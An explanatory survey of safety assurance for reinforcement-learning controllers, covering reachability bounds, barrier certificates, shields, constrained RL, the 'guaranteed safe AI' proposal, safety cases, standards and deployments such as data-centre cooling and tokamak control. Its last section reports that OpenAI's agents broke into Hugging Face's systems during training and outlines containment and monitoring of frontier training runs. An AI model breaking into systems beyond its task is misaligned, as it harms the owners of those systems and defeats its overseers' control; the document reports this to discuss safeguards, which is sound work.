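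Errors in the computed bounds can grow quickly from step to step. Suppose the robot starts between 0.8 and 1 metre from the wall and updates its speed every 0.1 seconds. At these distances it always moves towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, so after four steps it is between 0.6 and 0.8 metres away. Plain interval bounds give a range of 0.49 to 0.91 metres, about twice as wide, because they treat position and speed as unrelated. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop methods often greatly overestimated the range of reachable states.

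Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce these errors by applying linear bounds to the network and the robot's motion together. They compared their program, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems. The requirement held in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. It verified an adaptive cruise control over 50 time steps in half a second, while the other programs that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds.

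The largest systems that CLIPPER certified had six state variables. None of the programs could certify a quadrotor drone with 12, and Swift, the racing drone that beat champions, is also a quadrotor. CLIPPER could still analyze a 12-variable aircraft model, calculating its reachable states in 15 seconds, but the aircraft did not meet its requirement. The comparison replaced continuous motion with separate time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps, and the programs might rank differently on continuous motion.

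### Barrier certificates

Following the robot step by step covers only a limited time. A *barrier certificate* can cover an unlimited one. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) whenever x is not unsafe, where x′ is the next state and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

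If B is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at every later step. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the robot never reaches one.

The toy robot has a simple certificate, B(x) = −x, where x is the distance to the wall and a negative x means the robot has hit it. The robot starts at a positive distance, so B starts out negative, and B is positive in every unsafe state. The controller's speed in metres per second never exceeds the distance in metres, so the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each 0.1-second step. The next distance is therefore at least 0.9x, which satisfies the third condition with λ = 0.9.

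For more complicated systems, a learner and a verifier can search for B together. The learner trains a neural network to meet the three conditions on a sample of states. The verifier then searches all states for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. This repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. The process may never end, but the controller could still be safe, because the learner may have missed a valid certificate.

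Verification is usually the bottleneck. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains how to check such conditions with the program that won the competition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that linear bounds can handle significantly larger networks than earlier general-purpose solvers.

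### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate stops being valid if somebody leaves a crate in the robot's path, because some states that were safe are now unsafe. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate's network, which is a quick calculation. If that fails, they also adjust the policy, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. Finally, they check that the certificates are compatible wherever the robot can enter or leave the box.

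The repair method was tested on four small simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, with five obstacles introduced one after another. It succeeded every time. Retraining everything usually failed to finish within two hours, and when it did finish, it took 17.3 times as long as repair on average. Most repairs took seconds or tens of seconds, but the first one for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes. A real robot would need some other way to stay safe during the repair.

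After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable, since going around obstacles takes the robot longer.

The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that the robot's sensors report each new obstacle accurately. The repair checks a grid of states and covers the gaps between them by using a limit on how fast the functions can change. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion, so the method will be hard to extend to robots with many joints.

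### Shields and the braking rule

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that could break a safety rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to RL in 2018. A shield works without any analysis of the policy's internals, so it can protect a robot controlled by a network too large to verify.

The main requirement is that a safe action always remains available. A robot that brakes at b metres per second squared from a speed v needs a distance of

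v² / 2b

to stop. At 2 metres per second with braking of 2 metres per second squared, this is 4/4 = 1 metre. If the shield checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The shield therefore lets the policy continue at this speed only if there are at least 1.2 metres of clear floor ahead, and otherwise it brakes. If the model is correct, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy proposes.

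If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 4/2 = 2 metres to stop, but the shield still brakes only when the clear distance is between 1 and 1.2 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle at 1.3 to 1.4 metres per second. The shield applied its rule correctly, but the guarantee failed because it relied on a wrong model of the braking, much as a policy can fail when the simulator it was trained in is wrong.

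The designer could assume the weaker braking everywhere, but this makes the robot slower. If we ignore the delay between checks, a robot that can see only 1 metre ahead could drive at 2 metres per second assuming the stronger braking, but only 1.4 metres per second assuming the weaker.

Moving people complicate the rule. The robot takes one second to stop from 2 metres per second and travels 1 metre as it brakes. In that second, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.5 metres. The shield therefore needs 2.5 metres of clear floor, plus the allowance for the delay between checks. Even then, the person may walk into the robot after it has stopped, so the rule has to specify which contacts the robot is responsible for preventing.

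Lv and colleagues compared their repairs with a shield that plans ahead, using 200 runs for each task. The table shows the results on two of the tasks after three new obstacles were added.

| Task | Method | Successful runs | Average reward | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Certificate repair | 100% | 54.6 | 96 seconds |
| B1 | Shield | 97% | 51.3 | 573 seconds |
| B2 | Certificate repair | 100% | 94.7 | 115 seconds |
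| B2 | Shield | 99% | 93.1 | 159 seconds |

The shield on B1 intervened 1,354 times, and each intervention took computing time and could interrupt the task. This comparison favours repair because the obstacles did not move. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that a shield suits obstacles that come and go, such as people.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained RL* builds the safety requirement into training. Alongside the reward R, the designer defines a cost c, for example 1 for each collision, and sets a limit d. The training program then looks for the policy that will

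maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + …] ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit d, which penalizes collisions more heavily, and falls when the average cost is below d. The designer chooses d, the acceptable level of cost, instead of guessing the right penalty.

Both sides of this objective are expectations, so the limit applies to the average across episodes, not to each episode. Suppose a robot can choose between a fast and a slow policy, and the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode.

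| Policy | Average reward | Expected collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100 | 0.05 |
| Always slow | 80 | 0 |
| Fast in one episode out of five | 84 | 0.01 |

The third policy earns the most reward within the limit. Anyone who meets the robot during a fast episode still faces the full risk of 0.05 collisions, and any collision can be as severe as before. Setting the limit to zero would rule out the fast policy and reduce the reward by another four points.

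Constrained RL works with networks of any size because it requires no proof about the network. The program estimates the expected cost from practice episodes, so the limit holds only approximately, and only under the training conditions. By the rule of three, confirming even a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode would take about 300 episodes without a collision. Risk-averse training focuses on the worst episodes instead of the average, but it also needs many episodes to measure rare failures. Unless the robot trains in a simulator, it causes real collisions while it learns to avoid them.

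### What a proof can say about camera images

The braking rule is easy to write down because it refers to distance and speed. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of those values show a person. A designer therefore can't directly write "slow down whenever a person is in view" as a condition on the network's input.

Verifiers often check a simpler property instead: that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of problems involving a camera that a robot might carry indoors. The network must keep recognising an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Real robots shake far more than that. Such a proof also doesn't show that the network's original answer was correct, so a network that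 consistently mistakes a person for a coat stand could still pass.

Networks trained to make such proofs possible also tend to be less accurate when the guarantee has to cover larger changes to the input. Ladner and colleagues list networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One that was trained for changes of up to 2 steps per pixel, on a scale of 255, was right on 83.5% of unaltered photographs and provably right on 66.0% under any change of that size. With training and a guarantee for changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy was 57.2% on unaltered photographs and provable accuracy was 35.5%.

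For the taxiing controller, researchers trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation in the scene. The combined network takes only these four inputs, so designers can write requirements in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images didn't include a person or a puddle on the taxiway, the proof probably doesn't cover those cases.

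A shield has the same difficulty if it depends on a camera. When the vision network misses a person, the shield registers a clear floor and lets the robot drive on. A laser scanner helps, since it measures distance without recognising anything. If the camera and the scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Both could easily miss a glass door, so the designer also has to justify the assumption of independence.

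### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance from small controllers to powerful AI systems in general. Their co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
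- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

They start with the limits of testing and note that society already demands more than tests for aircraft and nuclear plants. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the rate is now below 0.4% per decade, and they attribute the drop to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering.

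The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argued in 2024 that formal proofs about the physical world can cover at best rough approximations over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in it will remain safe for n steps with a probability of at least

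(1 − ε)^n

This is a sensible way to express the uncertainty, but it requires a very accurate model. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a day without failure is only 42%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a billion. Establishing that by testing alone would take about 3,000 days without a model error, as long as it would take to show directly that the robot fails on at most one day in 1,000. The model still has an advantage, because engineers can reuse it when they retrain the policy and can support it with well-tested physics.

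Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant consequence of everything the AI might do. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's model. Their third reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least explicit. That makes them easier to criticise, though not more likely to be true.

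Specifications may be even harder to get right than models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, that its consequences depend on many facts about the world, and that a measurable substitute for it may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, as the score did in the boat race. One of their examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Nobody knows how to turn that phrase into a formula that covers a hot drink, a loose rug and a medicine given at the wrong time. They suggest combining several specifications, learning some of them from data, or using cautious rules that forbid more than necessary. They also point out that other approaches to AI safety need a statement of the goal. This is largely true, but a mistake in the specification becomes more dangerous if people take a proof to mean that the robot is safe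 in every sense.

The remaining obstacle is the effort needed to find proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work, with a short, trusted program checking each result. The 2026 competition offers some early support. According to Ladner and colleagues, an AI coding assistant largely wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. But even if verification software can be written faster, the number of cases to check still grows rapidly as networks and state spaces get larger.

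The proposal is most convincing for narrow requirements. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the full specification applies only in scenarios the designers have modelled. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety rules. The warehouse robot could similarly measure its braking every time it slows down and lower its top speed when the floor is slippery. This would protect people after the robot had braked once on the wet floor, but not if its first attempt to brake there was an emergency stop.

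## What evidence is required before such a system is put to use?

Before a company switches on a learned robot in a particular building, someone has to decide whether the proofs and test results are enough. Engineers justify that decision in a safety case, which links claims about the system to evidence. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases for systems built to precise specifications, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A learned policy has no full specification of its behaviour, so its safety case usually depends heavily on the equipment around it.

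### A safety case for a picking robot

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse wants an arm with a learned grasping policy to pick items out of a bin, and workers sometimes walk up to the bin to free a jammed item. The main claim might be that, in this work cell and under the listed conditions, the arm injures somebody badly enough to need medical treatment at most once in a million operating hours.

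The conditions might be that items weigh no more than 2 kilograms and have no sharp edges, the floor is level, only trained adults enter the area, and the policy's weights stay fixed at a named version. If the warehouse starts selling kitchen knives, the case stops applying until somebody revises it.

The engineers then list the hazards and say how they will control each one.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence |
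|---|---|---|
| The arm hits somebody who walks up to it | A laser scanner near the floor stops the arm when a person comes within 2 metres | Stopping times measured with the heaviest item; the scanner's known failure rate |
| The arm restarts while a worker's hand is in the bin | The arm restarts only when somebody presses a button outside the scanned area | Inspection of the circuit; attempts to restart the arm in other ways |
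| The gripper drops an item when an emergency stop cuts its power | A spring keeps the gripper closed | Drop tests with power cuts at random moments |
| The arm flings an item out of the cell | A separate controller limits speed, and a screen surrounds the cell | Throws at the highest speed the controller allows |

The engineers have to explain why 2 metres is enough. Suppose the robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake. It travels 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres before it stops, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The scanner detects legs, so the engineers add 0.85 metres for a person's outstretched arm, for a total of 1.95 metres.

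The dropped item is a hazard only because the engineers added an emergency stop. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of a fire suppression system, which reduces one danger but can itself fail. Engineers therefore repeat the hazard analysis whenever they change the design.

None of this uses the policy's success rate, which can't support the claim about injuries, as the grasping trials showed. Repeating a test of 10,000 grasps with people present would not help much. An arm that picks an item every six seconds would finish the test in under 17 hours. If no one were injured, the rule of three would only let us conclude that injuries happen less often than about once every 5.6 hours.

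### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

The University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a component trained by machine learning. It was designed for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RL as AMLAS-RL. The paper demonstrates AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. On the way, the vehicle should avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo.

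1. **Safety scoping.** The engineers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. This stage is the same for RL as for supervised learning. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** For a network that detects objects, engineers translate the system's requirements into acceptable rates of missed objects and false alarms. In RL, they usually can't call a single movement safe or unsafe without knowing what follows it, so the requirements describe whole sequences of behaviour. The engineers also mark requirements that conflict with the task, since the quickest route may cross an unsafe zone.
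3. **Data management.** Supervised learning starts with a dataset that engineers can check for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In RL, the simulator and the agent's own exploration produce the data. The simulator therefore has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the real operating conditions, and training has to return the agent to important situations often enough. The teams write plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
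4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward and train the policy. They record the reward function and the reasons for their choices, so that they can trace the cause if the policy earns its reward in an undesirable way.
5. **Model verification.** The separate team tests the policy in situations that could be dangerous. It measures collisions and other outcomes instead of relying on the reward.
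6. **Model deployment.** The engineers test the complete system and log its errors. For RL, the log has to cover the steps leading up to each error, because the decisive mistake may come long before the crash.

If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. This is sensible, but RL makes the stages harder to separate. The reward affects where the agent goes and therefore what data it collects, so a change in stage 4 can undermine the checks in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

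Exploration is also a hazard if the agent learns on real equipment, which is one reason developers use simulators. The safety case then needs evidence that the simulator is accurate. The example doesn't show how to provide this evidence, because there is no real vehicle to compare with the simulated one. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### The delivery vehicle's test results

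The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team started it close to the obstacle.

| Test | Trials | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Collisions (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' random test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team's random test | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

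The verification team ran 5,000 more trials and used them to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle. The model also met all three requirements, so only the targeted test exposed the problem. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3.

Reaching the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 trials passes a 60% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. Similarly, a success rate of 57.6% in 250 trials near the obstacle doesn't show that the true rate there is below 60%.

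The requirement on unsafe zones also limits the number of steps the vehicle may spend in them on each mission, but the tests compare that limit with an average across missions. The average could be 15.5 steps even if nearly three in four missions exceeded the limit of 20, provided the vehicle avoided the zones completely in the rest. A safety case has to check that the evidence measures the property being claimed.

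Some of the paper's printed formulas are also wrong. The model-checking formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and for colliding, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. A double negative in the reward formula turns the collision penalty into a bonus. The results suggest that the programs were correct, but these mistakes are easy to make, and in a working system they could lead to training or approving a dangerous vehicle.

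### Policies that keep learning

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outline a safety argument for policies that continue to learn after deployment. Engineers have to show that the system is operating in a safe configuration, that it can change to another one without introducing new hazards, and that if it can't, it will move safely into a fail-safe state.

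A safety argument requires monitors that detect warning signs before an accident. Bragg and Habli describe only the structure of the argument and leave the evidence to others. They also warn that excessive constraints can make a system less safe. For example, a car that stops whenever it is uncertain could cause a crash on a motorway.

### Rules for aircraft, robots and machinery

European aviation regulators have detailed proposals for machine learning but no finished rules for RL. Existing software standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for learned components, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), because they assume that engineers develop software from written requirements, whereas learned components are trained on data.

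In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension.

EASA (2026) added RL to a separate guidance document, the AI Concept Paper, in Proposed Issue 03. This draft also explores operations where the human user is remote or absent. The agency published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft will inform future rules, but manufacturers can't use it to certify an RL controller.

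In a paper for a September conference of regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants to show that the system works reliably within a declared set of operating conditions, provide tests that include abnormal and extreme cases, and explain how they will detect declining performance after deployment. The agency also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

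The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and the items it handles. This division matters because an arm that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a blade. The revision states safety function requirements more explicitly, adds cybersecurity requirements, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. That guidance includes limits on contact force, such as 140 newtons when a robot presses a person's hand against a surface.

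Robot makers commonly design safety functions to "performance level d", which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this for a learned policy by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with one robot. Makers of safety scanners can instead show it from the known failure rates of the parts, together with the use of duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests. The standard appears to have no specific requirements for validating a learned policy. A company can still let a policy choose a robot arm's movements if conventional safety functions limit the harm those movements can do.

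The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a component with such behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

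The wording leaves some doubt about whether a policy with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. In the warehouse example, the grasping policy would probably not need an independent assessment because the scanner performs the safety function. If the company replaced the scanner with a network trained to recognise hands, that network might well need one.

### Cooling systems, balloons and fusion plasmas

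RL and closely related methods have already controlled expensive physical equipment. In each case, engineers limited what the learned controller could do.

In 2018 Google and DeepMind let a learned system control the cooling of several Google data centres directly. An earlier version had only made recommendations to the operators. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and the operating limits, and the system chose the most efficient settings within those limits. It discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits and could take over with conventional rules if the learned system failed. Operators could also switch back to those rules at any time. The energy saving rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. In 2022 Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues reported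 savings of about 9% and 13% from reinforcement learning in live trials at two other commercial sites.

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon can't steer, but it can rise or sink into a wind blowing in a useful direction. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported training a policy in simulation to choose between rising, sinking and staying at the same height. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the policy kept balloons within 50 kilometres of a target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous controller. A simulator that Google researchers later released includes separate safety layers, which override commands that would take the balloon too low, put too much pressure on its envelope or drain its battery.

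A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a policy that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second in a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time, and each experiment lasted a few seconds at most. The researchers measured how closely the plasma followed its target shape, position and current. In one experiment, the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

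In the tokamak experiments in Lausanne, there was too little time for anyone to intervene by hand, so the researchers relied on training, the short duration of the experiments and the machine's ability to withstand a failure. A plasma that escapes control hits the wall and goes out. A small research tokamak can usually tolerate this, but a similar failure in a reactor-sized machine could do serious damage. The success in Lausanne is therefore not sufficient evidence for using the same policy in a machine of that size.

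These trials measured energy savings, time spent near a target and control accuracy, but not how often the policy would have caused damage without its safeguards. They are good evidence that RL can be useful within well-chosen limits, but much weaker evidence that the policies themselves are safe.

### When safeguards are enough

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. In the *dependability* approach, developers place little or no trust in the learned component and rely on simpler systems to guard it. In the *trustworthiness* approach, they try to justify confidence in the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first but expect most systems to need some of both.

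A guard can make dangerous movements much rarer. Suppose a policy attempts a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and a guard fails to stop one such movement in 10,000. A dangerous movement then happens about once in a million hours. Making the policy ten times safer would help as much as making the guard ten times more reliable, but engineers can analyse a simple guard far more easily than a large network. As with the camera and the laser scanner, this calculation assumes that the two failures are independent.

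Guards work well when simple measurements can detect danger and the system has a safe state to fall back on. A thermometer can show that a data centre is getting too hot, and conventional cooling can take over. The data centre also warms slowly enough for an operator to help, whereas a robot arm can reach a worker's hand in a fraction of a second. For the warehouse robot, the scanner and the stop circuit are enough to control the main risk to people, however strangely the policy behaves.

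This approach is much weaker when safety depends on the policy's own judgement. In a robot that lifts patients out of bed, a force limit can prevent some injuries, but no simple sensor can detect whether a patient is in pain or about to slip, and stopping halfway through a lift could be as dangerous as continuing. The robot has to assess the situation to choose a safe action, so a guard would need to make much the same assessment.

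Self-driving cars have this problem too, because a guard needs to recognise other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped and then tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible fallback, but its software had misjudged the collision and the car dragged her for several yards. The accident shows that even a fallback can depend on correct perception, although it was not a test of RL.

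Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce dependence on the learned component, such as using different kinds of perception systems and defining very narrow operating conditions. They also propose layers of guards, in which a guard that uses machine learning has a simpler guard of its own. These measures can limit harm, but they don't remove the need for evidence about the component itself. A final guard that only brakes can't choose between braking and steering when either could injure somebody. For such decisions, the safety case needs direct evidence that the learned system judges the situation correctly.

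### Safety cases for training language models

Developers also use RL to train language models, which can cause harm during training if they have access to computers and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier RL training run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

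Under OpenAI's guidelines for RL training, which do not apply to deployment, developers should document how training discourages harmful behaviour, how they contain the model, and how they monitor its actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that another team member should write a dissenting report, that each senior reviewer should be able to veto the run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

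OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases by November, and argues for training frontier models without live internet access. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as in its early stages. A dissenting report and vetoes should help expose weak arguments, but the writer and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.
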